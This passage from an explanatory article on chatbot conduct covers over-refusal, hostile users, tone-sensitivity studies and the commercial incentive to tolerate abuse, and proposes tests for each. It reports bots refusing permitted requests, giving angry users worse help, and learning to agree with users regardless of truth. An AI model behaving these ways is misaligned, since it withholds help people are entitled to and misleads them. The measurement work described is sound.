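The bot can avoid many of these errors by judging the requested output rather than the wording of the message. Explaining a hateful leaflet does little harm even if the user has lied about being a historian, but writing a better one is harmful whoever asks for it. When the purpose is unclear, the bot can ask one question before deciding. Developers should run the test again after any training that makes the bot refuse more firmly, since such training can increase over-refusal, as the WildReward example suggests.

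### Angry users who still need help

Most hostile messages in Searchable's data came after the chatbot had made a mistake, so a bot that withdraws at the first swear word would often penalise users for its own mistakes.

Current models seem to distinguish frustration from abuse fairly well. Guey and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never insulted the bot. The model left for good in only 1 of these 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 abusive conversations about the same tasks. The comparison was small, and the two kinds of conversation differed in more than the insults.

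A subtler risk is that the bot stays in the conversation but gives worse help. NEWStalk 870 reports that Searchable found complaints containing profanity were less likely to get a fix. The swearing may not be the cause, since people probably swear more about problems that are harder to solve.

Tests that change only the tone of a request have produced conflicting results. EconoTimes describes a 2024 paper by Yin and colleagues in which rude wording often lowered performance in English, Chinese and Japanese. In a 50-question test by Dobariya and Kumar in 2025, however, ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite ones, a difference of only two answers.

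A developer can measure the harm to angry users in the same way, by sending identical requests in a calm and an angry tone and comparing how many the bot solves. The requests should include follow-ups to a wrong answer, because that is when people most often lose their temper. If the bot solves 80% of the calm requests but only 65% of the angry ones, it is giving angry users less help, even if it never refuses.

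### When tolerating abuse keeps users

Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate abuse of their chatbots. An abusive user still counts as an active user, may pay for a subscription, and might quit if the bot objects or ends the conversation. This motive is probably strongest for companion apps, because their product is agreeable company.

In 2018, Cercas Curry and Rieser warned that because developers judged chatbots by customer satisfaction, a system could learn to agree with its users "regardless of what is factually or morally right". Later work supports the warning. When Pang and colleagues made a bot favour replies that were likely to get any answer at all, it became more controversial and less friendly. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but not that any particular company has tolerated abuse because of it.

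A company could measure the incentive by randomly assigning users who send abuse to a bot that plays along or one that states a limit, then counting how many in each group return within a month and how many are abusive again. Suppose each group has 1,000 users. With the bot that plays along, 700 return and 300 are abusive again. With the bot that states a limit, 640 return and 180 are abusive again. Stating the limit therefore means that 60 fewer users return and 120 fewer repeat the abuse. A company that tracks only how many users return would miss the reduction in abuse.
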